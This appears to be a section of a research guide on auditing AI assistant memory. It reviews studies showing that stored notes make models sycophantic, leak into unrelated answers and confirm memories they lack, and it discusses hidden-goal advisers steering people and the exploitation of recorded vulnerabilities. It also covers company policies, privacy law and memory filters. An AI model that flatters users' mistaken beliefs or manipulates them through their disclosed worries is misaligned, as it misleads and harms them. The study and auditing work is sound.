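| Earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Memory raised sycophancy above the chat-history level in all five models. On the moral dilemmas, every model's rate at least tripled with one or more of the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8%.

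For GPT-5.2, the effect on science and medicine was only two or three extra errors per 100 questions. The effect on moral questions was much larger, perhaps because a model can treat the user's stated principle as the standard for its answer. That would be reasonable for a question about music, but MIST uses dilemmas whose right answer people had largely agreed on.

Mem0's notes on the moral chats were enough to cause this, though they averaged only 47 tokens, or about 35 words. Those notes were all the memory the model had, so a single note might have less influence in a real memory store, which held about 32 entries on average in Zannettou's audit.

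### What extraction leaves out

Extraction is the step in which a memory system turns a chat into short notes. To measure how much it contributes to sycophancy, Bensal and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time. On the moral dilemmas, the sycophancy rate was 31.2% with extracted notes in the usual memory prompt, 21.4% with the whole chat in the same prompt, and 12.6% with the whole chat in a minimal prompt. Extraction is therefore a large contributor, as the study concludes, but presenting text to the model as "memories" also has a separate effect.

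Shortening alone doesn't explain the problem. The team replaced the notes with summaries of many different lengths, and sycophancy was lower than with the notes at every length. What the notes omit seems to matter more than how short they are, and a second experiment shows what some of them omit. It varied how the earlier chat went, with these sycophancy rates on the moral dilemmas:

| Earlier chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
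|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supports the mistaken user | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant objects, but the user doesn't give way | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant objects and the user accepts the correction | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The assistant's objection made almost no difference with Mem0, so Mem0's notes must usually leave out the correction. Zep's notes seem to keep more of it. All three systems did much better when the user took the claim back. People often drop a subject without saying "you're right", and a system that relies mainly on what the user says will record the mistaken claim as a current belief.

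Extraction may also remove a user's doubt, but MIST doesn't test this separately. An auditor could test it with two versions of a chat, one in which the user says "antibiotics help with colds" and one in which they say "I think antibiotics help with colds, but I'm not sure". If both produce the memory "User believes antibiotics cure colds", extraction has recorded a weakly held belief as a firm one and lost a sign that the user may be open to persuasion.

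Bensal and colleagues also tried three fixes on Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced moral sycophancy from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages in memory extraction reduced it to 20.3%, but the notes tended to attribute both the mistake and the correction to the user. Replacing the notes with summaries that recorded who said what reduced it the most, to 12.8%. The summaries also did slightly better than the notes on a separate test of factual recall, though the team expects them to get worse as contradictory claims build up over a longer history.

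Keeping the correction doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tasks, the memory system A-Mem always retrieved both a user's mistaken preference and the evidence against it. The small model Qwen3-8B still answered only 26% of those questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 83% correctly with the same memory system. An auditor therefore has to test the notes with the model that will use them.

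Notes about a user's correct beliefs can also improve later answers. When the MIST user was right and the model had been wrong, the model used Mem0's notes to correct about 87% of its moral answers and 38% of its scientific ones. An assistant that never recorded beliefs would lose this benefit.

### Profiles of real students

Unlike MIST, which uses invented chats, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park et al., 2026) uses real ones. They came from 38 students at American colleges, who used the study's chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. A language model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had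 done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |

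The changes are regression estimates, so adding them to the first column only approximates the final rate. Unlike the full conversations, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profiles' contents, but their study can't separate the two effects.

They also gave the models long conversations containing nothing about the user. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so much of the effect that the students' conversations had on these two models may be unrelated to who the students were. This is the best reason to include an unrelated note in the basic test.

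For political questions, the students themselves rated how closely explanations matched their views. Giving the model access to their conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could infer a student's politics from them. This suggests that what a model has learned about someone's beliefs can affect how it explains an issue, although the test used full chats instead of memory profiles.

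### The right profile and the wrong one

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared a matching description of the user with a description of someone else. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people, each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim, and tested 14 models on them. They counted agreement as a failure only when the assistant should have challenged the claim.

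Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of someone else changed it very little. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

The comparison rules out the possibility that any profile would have had the same effect. It doesn't quite show that models defer to a person's identity, because the team wrote each message with a particular person in mind, so that person's profile was probably also more relevant to the topic.

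The effect also weakened as the profile got further from the message. When about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding separated the two, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points above the level with no context. An auditor who tests only the first message of a chat could therefore overestimate how much an entry affects the answers to later ones.

### Notes that turn up in unrelated answers

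A note can also affect answers to unrelated questions, such as when a user asks for help with a cover letter and the assistant mentions their divorce. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of leakage with 200 questions, each accompanied by a set of memory entries. Another 200 questions tested sycophancy, and 100 tested whether models used entries that were relevant.

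The median model failed on 53% of the leakage questions and 97% of the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 4% and 59%. Swapping the memories between questions reduced leakage by a factor of 2 to 12, so the leakage failures depended on which memory was paired with which question.

These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept only those that did. They also counted a question as failed if any of its three answers was bad. If each failed question had just one bad answer, a 53% failure rate could mean that only about 18% of answers were bad, and a 97% rate that only about 32% were.

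The results are more useful for showing which notes are risky. The worst leakage was from notes about education and formative experiences into answers to health questions, where the average failure rate was at least 61%. Most definitions of a sensitive entry wouldn't cover a note about someone's schooldays, yet such a note could distort medical advice.

When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered the notes, giving the models only those worded very similarly to the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed on 97% of the questions that needed a note, up from 20%. The researchers conclude that the most effective remedy is to avoid storing inappropriate notes, or at least to avoid reusing them indiscriminately.

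### Three kinds of sycophancy

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, distinguish three ways in which an assistant with memory can agree too much:

- Fact-level sycophancy, in which it accepts a false statement.
- Value-level sycophancy, in which it takes the user's side in a moral or social dilemma whatever the circumstances.
- Memory-level sycophancy, in which it confirms a memory that isn't in its store.

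The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people, and 400 of the questions test sycophancy. A language model scores each answer for resistance to sycophancy, from 0 to 100, so higher is better. These are the scores with no memory and with Mem0:

| Kind | GPT-4o-mini, no memory | GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
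| Fact | 81.0 | 44.4 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Value | 83.4 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 62.3 |
| Memory | 68.5 | 22.2 | 26.4 | 17.1 |

Many OP-Bench questions invite agreement by including the false or exaggerated claim, unlike MIST's questions. OP-Bench therefore tests whether memory makes an assistant more susceptible to leading questions, while MIST tests whether an old belief can change the answer to a neutral question.

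The memory-level scores matter for auditing. If an auditor asks, "Do you remember my divorce?", an assistant may say yes even if it has no note of one. A neutral question, such as "What is my marital status?", is safer.

OP-Bench also tests for irrelevance, using questions unrelated to the user's interests. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references fell from 99.9 to 48.2 when it used the Mem0 memory system. The memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question.

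### Hardship and feelings

None of these tests measures the effect of a recorded emotion on its own. The closest evidence comes from *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. A typical question asks how a person named Kevin is most likely to feel about an unexpected promotion. The answer shouldn't depend on who is asking, and the team removed questions where reviewers thought it might.

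The models answered with no memory, with the profile of an advantaged user, and with the profile of a disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9%, 80.1% and 77.4%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%. Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models. It usually fell, although GPT-OSS 20B improved.

Most of Claude's drop came from having any profile, with hardship adding less than three points, while hardship accounted for more than half of DeepSeek-R1's drop. A record of someone's poverty can therefore change how a model interprets other people's feelings. But each profile covered family, money and social connections together, so the study doesn't show what effect a single note such as "User is lonely" would have.

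### Persuading users and keeping them talking

Sycophancy tests measure how much an assistant shifts towards the user's views, whereas persuasion changes what the user thinks or does. An assistant could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a note that Maya is lonely could help an assistant sell her something she had never shown interest in, even if the assistant never agreed with her about anything.

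Jiang and colleagues gave assistants a hidden business goal and had language models judge the replies, so their study doesn't measure whether the replies would have persuaded anyone. The customers' worries were also in the current message, not in memory. The study summarises earlier experiments on people, which had mixed results. GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, but tailoring political messages to their readers made them little more persuasive. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of people choosing the worse option five to eight times higher, and people still rated them as helpful.

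The closest test of memory itself is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The study randomly assigned 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and nothing for a third.

Memory didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or more willing to accept impossible suggestions. It may have made them slightly more willing to accept plausible ones, and their disclosures increased slightly faster from day to day. Both findings came from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of outcomes examined. The study also didn't separate notes about vulnerabilities from other notes. It set each conversation at 15 to 20 minutes, so it can't show whether memory keeps people talking.

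Other evidence on engagement is no stronger. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which personalisation had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found an assistant. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions and found that the type of memory didn't predict satisfaction. But sessions got higher ratings when they continued earlier topics or mentioned details specific to the user, so memory could still improve ratings if an assistant used it well.

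*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This is a correlation and doesn't involve memory, but the number of messages remaining in a conversation would be a useful outcome to measure in an experiment on memory.

No published study appears to have tested whether storing users' vulnerabilities makes an assistant more persuasive or keeps users talking longer. Two papers from late 2026 treat related questions as open. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* lists whether an assistant "exploits concerns disclosed earlier" as a question researchers should ask. *MERIT*, which presents a memory system for persuasive dialogue, describes long-term memory designed for persuasion as a gap in earlier work.

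In a direct test, researchers would randomly give some volunteers' assistants a note about one of the volunteer's real worries and others a neutral note of the same length. Half the assistants in each group would also have a harmless goal, such as getting people to choose one charity over another. Volunteers could leave whenever they liked, and the researchers would compare what they chose and how long they talked. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people persuaded would take about 1,100 people per group, more than Akbulut and colleagues had in total.

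### Turning the results into severity weights

An auditor can combine these measurements into a severity weight, which estimates how much harm an entry does through later answers:

weight = number of relevant questions × rise in bad answers × cost of a bad answer

The first factor is how many of the user's next 1,000 questions the entry could affect, which the auditor can estimate from chat logs. The auditor can measure the second by asking the assistant the same question with and without the entry. The third is a judgement of harm, for example on a scale from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a danger to health). Several people should assign these ratings without seeing the other two numbers.

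Ordinary notes need weights too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference such as "keep it brief" can silently remove critical information from later answers. In tests on choices that depend on the user's values, two models with neutral memory never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers.

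In the table below, the first four figures for the rise in bad answers are rounded from published results. The rise for short answers, the numbers of questions and the costs are invented.

| Entry | Rise in bad answers | Relevant questions per 1,000 | Extra bad answers | Cost of each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken moral belief | 40 points | 5 | 2.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| The same belief, after the user took it back | 6 points | 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
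| A history of poverty and family trouble | 8 points | 30 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | 7 points | 100 | 7.0 | 2 | 14.0 |
| "User prefers short answers." | 1 point | 600 | 6.0 | 2 | 12.0 |
| "User feels lonely on Sunday evenings." | Not measured | 20 | Unknown | 3 | Unknown |

The two moral rows use MIST's results for Mem0, the third row uses DeepSeek-R1's drop in emotional understanding, and the fourth row uses the average effect of a matching profile. These studies define a bad answer differently, so the figures are only starting values until the auditor has tested the actual entries.

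The preference for short answers gets twice the weight of the mistaken moral belief because it affects 120 times as many questions. Its weight is also much harder to measure. If the auditor asked 200 questions with the preference recorded and 200 without it, and bad answers rose from 1% without it to 2% with it, the 95% interval for the rise would be about −1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and the weight could be from −17 to 41. Narrowing the interval for the rise to half a point either side would take about 4,500 questions with the preference and 4,500 without it.

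The loneliness entry should stay "unknown" because a zero would make it look safe. The weights leave out harm from persuasion and from other people reading the store, so an auditor should report those risks separately.

Adding up the weights in a store gives a rough measure of the user's exposure, provided that the notes don't strengthen or cancel one another. To find out whether the memory writer tends to record more harmful notes, the auditor also has to weight the statements that were left out, by writing the note each would have produced and testing it in the same way. If the recorded statements have an average weight of 3 and the others an average of 1, the memory writer tends to record statements that do more harm later, whether or not anyone would call them sensitive.

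## Judging whether an entry should have been recorded

A severity weight isn't enough to determine whether the assistant should have recorded a fact, because a harmful entry may also protect the user, and recording a harmless one may be illegal or go against the user's wishes. The three users below are hypothetical, and none of them asked the assistant to remember anything.

| User | What the user typed | Entry |
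|---|---|---|
| Omar | "Can I leave the almonds out of this cake? I'm allergic to nuts." | "User has a nut allergy." |
| Ruth | "Help me explain a gap in my CV. I was in hospital after a suicide attempt in 2019." | "User attempted suicide in 2019." |
| Maya | "Soup recipe for one, please. Sundays are lonely since I moved." | "User feels lonely on Sundays." |

An auditor can judge these entries by the company's own rules, the law, the user's wishes and the user's benefit, but these standards often conflict. For example, Anthropic doesn't let Claude save a user's immigration status, even if the user asks. Someone who needs monthly advice about a visa might want Claude to remember their status, and would probably get better answers if it did.

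### What the companies promise

Of the four standards, the company's own rules are the easiest for outsiders to apply, if the company has committed to any. The table shows whether each company's published rules allow its assistant to record these facts without being asked.

| Company and date of rule | Health facts (Omar, Ruth) | Loneliness (Maya) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
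| Anthropic, November 2026 | Only if the user has opted in | Unclear |
| Google, April 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Microsoft, August 2026 | Not outside Copilot Health | Unclear |

OpenAI has published two different rules about remembering sensitive information. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about a review of users' chats in 2025, still said in September 2026 that ChatGPT "is trained not to proactively remember sensitive information" such as health details. But by June, Garimella was describing different wording in the main memory FAQ. In late October, the FAQ read, "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." OpenAI may have forgotten to update the older page.

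An auditor can test only the older wording. If ChatGPT often recorded allergies without being asked, that would be evidence against the older rule. The newer sentence is a warning that would be true even of an assistant that recorded every illness users mentioned. It also describes past behaviour more accurately, since the entries in Zannettou's study were mostly unrequested and included dozens about health.

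Anthropic has the most detailed rule. The first time Claude declines to save something about a sensitive topic, such as health or religion, it shows a notice that lets the user allow these topics. If the user agrees, Claude shows another notice whenever it saves an entry about one of them, and switching the setting off later removes those entries. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

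Xu and colleagues point out that Anthropic's list doesn't name emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or traumatic events. The list ends with "other similar areas", which might cover Maya's loneliness, but an auditor can't tell whether it does. Counting such entries separately would be fairer than calling them breaches.

Microsoft says the consumer version of Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data". The optional Copilot Health feature is an exception, because it uses a health profile to personalise answers. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft makes a weaker promise, that Copilot is designed not to personalise its replies based on topics such as age, health and politics. Copilot could keep that promise and still store those facts. When Jarin and colleagues audited Copilot, it eventually gave one invented user's date of birth. This looks like demographic data,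 though Copilot may have found it in an old chat instead of a memory entry.

Google promises less. At the end of April 2026, it told users on its privacy page that if memory was on, Gemini "may use sensitive info you provided in your chats", according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. When users save items themselves, Google mentions refusing only information that may violate its terms of service. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health. Gemini could avoid such assumptions and still keep a record of Ruth's suicide attempt.

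If Gemini and Copilot both recorded Omar's allergy, only Microsoft would have broken its own rule. An auditor who counted only broken promises would therefore favour companies that promise less.

### What the law requires

Regardless of a company's own memory policy, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows it to process only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. If the purpose is to give Maya a soup recipe, the company doesn't need to record that she is lonely. But if the purpose is "personalising future conversations", almost any fact might help one day, and the principle would exclude very little. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, partly to prevent this. An auditor should therefore look up the company's stated purpose and check what each entry contributes to it.

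Omar's allergy and Ruth's suicide attempt are also health data, which the GDPR forbids companies to process unless an exception applies. The most likely exception is explicit consent. Mentioning an allergy to get help with a cake isn't obviously consent to a lasting record of it, so an assistant that asks first is more likely to comply than one that records health facts by default. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only when that person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it wouldn't normally cover Omar or Ruth.

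In April 2026, Google added memory to the list of Gemini features for which it relies on users' consent, as ConductAtlas shows. It also dropped a phrase that had restricted personalisation based on past chats to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Consent to memory in general may not count as explicit consent for health data, so an auditor should save the exact screen where the user agreed.

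Users also have rights over entries that a company recorded lawfully. They can get a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased, for example after withdrawing consent. Loomba and Leong note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that memory entries are usually stored where a company can search them, much like records in an ordinary customer database. This makes these rights easier to apply to an entry than to what a model learned in training.

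Loomba and Leong also show how an entry can become inaccurate. A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system concludes that the user is no longer allergic. A mistake like this could be worse for Omar than no entry, because he may have stopped mentioning his allergy once he saw that the assistant knew about it. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

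California's privacy law, the CCPA, gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete their data. Loomba and Leong explain that it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so "User may need emotional support" can count even if the user never said it. The CCPA also requires companies to keep their data collection proportionate. For sensitive data such as health information, it mainly lets people limit certain uses afterwards, while the GDPR requires the company to have a valid exception beforehand. Recording Ruth's suicide attempt by default could therefore be lawful in California but unlawful in Germany.

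Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Recording a fact doesn't reach that threshold on its own. An assistant that used a record of extreme poverty to push someone into a ruinous loan might well reach it. An app that used Maya's loneliness to bring her back every Sunday probably wouldn't, unless someone could show that the visits did her serious harm. Loneliness is also unlikely to count as a specific social situation, since the Act's examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

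An auditor can't rule on these questions but can give a regulator evidence, such as the stated purpose, the consent screen, the entry, and the company's response to a request for access or deletion.

### Three entries, four standards

People differ in what they want an assistant to remember. In interviews by Xu and colleagues, one participant hoped an assistant would "get to know me a little bit", while another treated some emotional remarks like diary entries, to share in the moment and never hear about again. An auditor could show each donor 20 recorded and 20 unrecorded statements from their own chats, mixed together, and ask which ones an assistant should keep. Donors shouldn't know which statements were recorded, because people may be inclined to accept an entry that already exists.

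The user's benefit is easier to measure, at least for facts that affect answers, because an auditor can ask the assistant the same questions with and without the entry. The table gives a rough judgement of each entry by all four standards.

| Entry | Company rules | EU law | User's wishes | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's nut allergy | Depends on the product | Probably needs explicit consent | Probably wants it kept | Large |
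| Ruth's suicide attempt | Depends on the product | Probably needs explicit consent | Hard to guess | Uncertain |
| Maya's loneliness | Often unclear | Hard to justify as necessary | Hard to guess | Not measured |

Omar's case is the best argument for remembering sensitive facts. The entry could prevent serious harm, and it spares him from mentioning his allergy in every chat. Anthropic uses a gluten allergy as its example of why someone might allow sensitive topics. But Claude has only one setting for all sensitive topics, so if Omar turns it on for his allergy, he also allows entries about his religion and politics.

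It can also be hard to predict which medical facts will matter. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller whose nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth, based on lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is one success, and the story would probably not have been told if the advice had been useless, but it shows that a rule against all health entries can prevent useful advice.

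Ruth mentioned her 2019 suicide attempt to explain a gap in her CV. If she later writes that she can't see a way forward, an assistant that remembers the attempt might take the message more seriously. But the same entry might also lead it to answer every question about medicine with a crisis line, or to mention the attempt in a cover letter. If the memory writer shortened the entry to "User is suicidal", it would present something that happened years ago as her current state.

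Some of the protection may be available without an ordinary entry. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that safety features may use "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory turned off. This use is separate from personalisation, so it shouldn't affect Ruth's recipes or job applications. But an auditor who examines only the memory store may miss some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

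The entry "User often cooks for one" would keep the part of Maya's remark that is useful for later recipes and leave out her loneliness. The assistant could still respond to that in the conversation where she mentioned it.

When the standards conflict, an auditor needs an order of priority. It seems reasonable to report any breach of the law or the company's rules, even if the user is happy with the entry. If both allow the entry, the auditor should normally follow the user's wishes, and can judge the entry by its benefit if the user has expressed none. Under this order, Omar's assistant should ask before recording his allergy, Ruth's should leave out the suicide attempt unless she asks for it to be recorded, and Maya's should record at most that she cooks for one.

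Xu and colleagues argue for caution when a user has chosen to protect a category, because an assistant can add a missing fact later but can't easily undo an unwanted record. This argument is convincing for Ruth but less so for Omar, because a missing allergy record could harm him before he notices it's missing. The assistant could solve this by asking "Shall I remember your nut allergy?", but asking after every sensitive remark would soon annoy people.

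### Testing whether a memory system obeys a rule

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) test whether memory systems follow rules about what not to retain, as part of a wider set of benchmarks. They wrote 96 one-sentence facts, eight in each of 12 categories, including health, finance, travel and pets. They also wrote 12 rules, each prohibiting one category, such as "Do not retain the user's health information."

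The researchers tested every fact under every rule, which gave 96 cases where the system should drop the fact and 1,056 where it should keep it. The system has to drop a sentence about an illness under one rule and keep the same sentence under the other eleven. A system that dropped anything sensitive would therefore lose points.

The researchers ran the test on MilaMem, a memory system built for the study, with and without a filter. The filter is a language model that reads each incoming fact along with the user's rule and either stores or drops the fact. They then searched the memory for each fact, using the fact's own text as the query.

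| Version of MilaMem | Prohibited facts recalled | Permitted facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Up to 100% | 100% |
| Filter before storage | Up to 15.6% | 84.5% |

The figures for prohibited facts are upper limits because the researchers counted a prohibited fact as a failure if the filter let it in, whether or not the search later found it. The version without a filter therefore automatically failed on every prohibited fact. But it almost certainly did recall them, since it recalled every permitted one.

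For a user with one rule, the filter would on average drop about 7 of the 8 prohibited facts and lose about 14 of the 88 permitted ones. Across the whole test, it lost 164 permitted facts and correctly excluded at least 81 prohibited ones, or about two losses for each correct exclusion. Some of the lost facts may fit two categories. The researchers used keyword checks to separate the categories, but they didn't have people validate the result.

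This is still much better than AdaMem, which stored most of what its user wanted left out. But AdaMem's instructions were more complex than a ban on a named category.

Real conversations would also be harder for MilaMem's filter. MilaMem stores a message as the user wrote it, and the filter keeps or drops whole entries, so a rule against health data could remove Omar's question about almonds along with his allergy. None of the 12 categories covers feelings, so the test can't show whether a rule about loneliness would work. Goel and colleagues have results for this test only from MilaMem, because the other memory systems in their study, including Mem0 and Letta, offered no way to set filter rules.

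Software can also filter notes later, when it retrieves them. An assistant using MilaMem without a filter disclosed something inappropriate in 57.6% of 729 tasks that involved writing a message to someone. Filtering the retrieved notes reduced this to 31.8%, while the share of helpful messages fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. But the facts stay in the store, where anyone with access to the account might find them.

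Storing everything and relying on users to ask for deletion worked worse. MilaMem carried out 47 of 100 deletion requests, Letta 19, and the other three memory systems none. Deletion also often failed in the consumer products that Jarin and colleagues tested, which strengthens the case for applying the rule before anything is stored.

### Blocking a category before storage

Xu and colleagues built a gate called Fence that does this with the 15 categories from their survey. It blocks all 15 by default, and users can unblock any they want the assistant to remember. A language model checks each message. If it detects a blocked category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory, shows the user which category it found, and deletes the conversation after 24 hours. The user can extend that to a week, keep the conversation in the chat history without adding it to memory, or make it a normal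 conversation again.

The researchers tested four models as possible classifiers on the 1,300 messages that people had labelled. The table shows how many of the correct category labels each model found and how many of its own labels were correct.

| Model | Sensitive labels found | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.7% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 66.4% |
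| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 64.4% |

Fence's classifier is Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run locally. It missed nearly one in five sensitive labels, and almost a third of the labels it gave were wrong. Running it locally doesn't keep the messages private, though, because the prototype uses Google's Gemini to write the replies.

Because one flagged message blocks an entire conversation, even a low false-alarm rate can block many harmless conversations. If the gate wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary messages, and its mistakes were independent, it would block about a third of 20-message conversations that contain nothing sensitive. The same design helps catch real disclosures, since a gate that misses the first mention of a divorce may catch the second.

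Fifteen people tried Fence in sessions of about an hour. All of them had wanted an assistant not to retain something they'd told it. Each used a fictional scenario based on their own experience in two versions of a chat program, one with ordinary memory controls and one with the same controls plus Fence. Some started with Fence and others without it.

| Median rating | Ordinary controls | With Fence | People who gave Fence a higher rating |
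|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Mental effort | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The improvements in understanding, trust and usability were statistically significant, but the fall in mental effort wasn't. Participants had less to clean up afterwards, but they had to choose categories in advance and decide when to override the gate.

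The researchers asked the 15 participants using the ordinary version to assume that they didn't want the assistant to retain the information. Only three found the memory settings on their own, while seven asked the chatbot to forget the information and two deleted the conversation. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that users want an entry just because they haven't deleted it.

Xu and colleagues also report that participants didn't feel the stronger protection made the assistant less useful. That is weak evidence, because a missing entry causes trouble weeks later, when Omar asks for another cake recipe and has to remember to mention nuts. The study didn't include a later conversation like that. It also didn't measure how often sensitive facts got past the gate in use, so it is stronger evidence that people liked Fence than that Fence protected them.

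One participant pointed out that a long-running chat may contain months of useful context, all of which Fence would keep out of memory because of one sensitive remark. Another suggested removing only the identifying details and keeping the rest. Fence also deletes flagged chats unless the user steps in before the deadline, so a false alarm can destroy a useful conversation.

The 15 categories are still too broad for some choices. Omar's allergy and Ruth's suicide attempt both count as health information, so a rule that blocks one also blocks the other. Xu and colleagues suggest letting users make exceptions for individual facts, such as an allergy, while the rest of the category stays blocked.

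### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough information to repeat an audit and to disagree with its judgements. Suppose an auditor invents 30 people and gives an assistant 40 facts about each, half of them sensitive. The report might contain these details:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | Assistant's web version 8.2, free plan, Germany, 1 October to 30 November 2026 |
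| Settings | Memory on, sensitive topics off, personalised ads off |
| Company's rule | No health topics by default, copied on the first and last day |
| Statements made | 600 sensitive, 600 other, all published |
| Statements recorded | 150 sensitive (25%), 120 other (20%) |
| Labelling accuracy | Found 188 of 200 sensitive entries, left 294 of 300 others unflagged |
| Selection ratio | 1.25, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.63 |
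| Breaches of the company's rule | 38 health facts recorded without an opt-in |
| Severity | Average weight of 3.1 for recorded statements and 2.8 for unrecorded ones, with 14 not measured |

The app version and settings can change the result. Anthropic says that older versions of Claude's mobile app don't save sensitive topics, even when the user has allowed them, because those versions can't show the notice. An auditor who tested an old version could mistake this limitation for caution. The company's rule also belongs in the report, because a reader who looks it up six months later may find a different one.

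The report should list the 930 unrecorded statements as well as the 270 recorded ones, or nobody can check the selection ratio. Real donors' statements need more protection, so an auditor might publish only the counts by category and let other researchers examine the originals under supervision.

If all 1,200 statements were independent, the interval for the ratio would run from 1.01 to 1.54, which would suggest a slight preference for sensitive facts. If correlation between statements from the same person makes the standard error a quarter larger, the interval becomes 0.96 to 1.63. That includes 1, so this audit hasn't shown a preference. The auditor should report this result next to the 38 health facts, because recording those broke the company's rule whether or not the assistant favoured them.

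Severity should have its own line too, since the ratio could be near 1 even if a few entries were very harmful. The 14 statements without a weight should stay in the count as "not measured".

Goel and colleagues have developed a standard documentation card for memory systems that covers how a system works, who controls it and how it performs in tests. Companies could fill in much of the card themselves. Xu and colleagues also want companies to publish definitions and borderline examples for each protected category, with a dated history of changes. An auditor could then look up whether a company counts loneliness as sensitive before testing its assistant on it.

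Finally, the auditor should name the standard behind each criticism. In this example, recording the 38 health facts broke the company's own rule, and a regulator would have to decide whether it also broke the law. The audit can't show how many of those facts real people would have wanted the assistant to keep, because its 30 users were invented.
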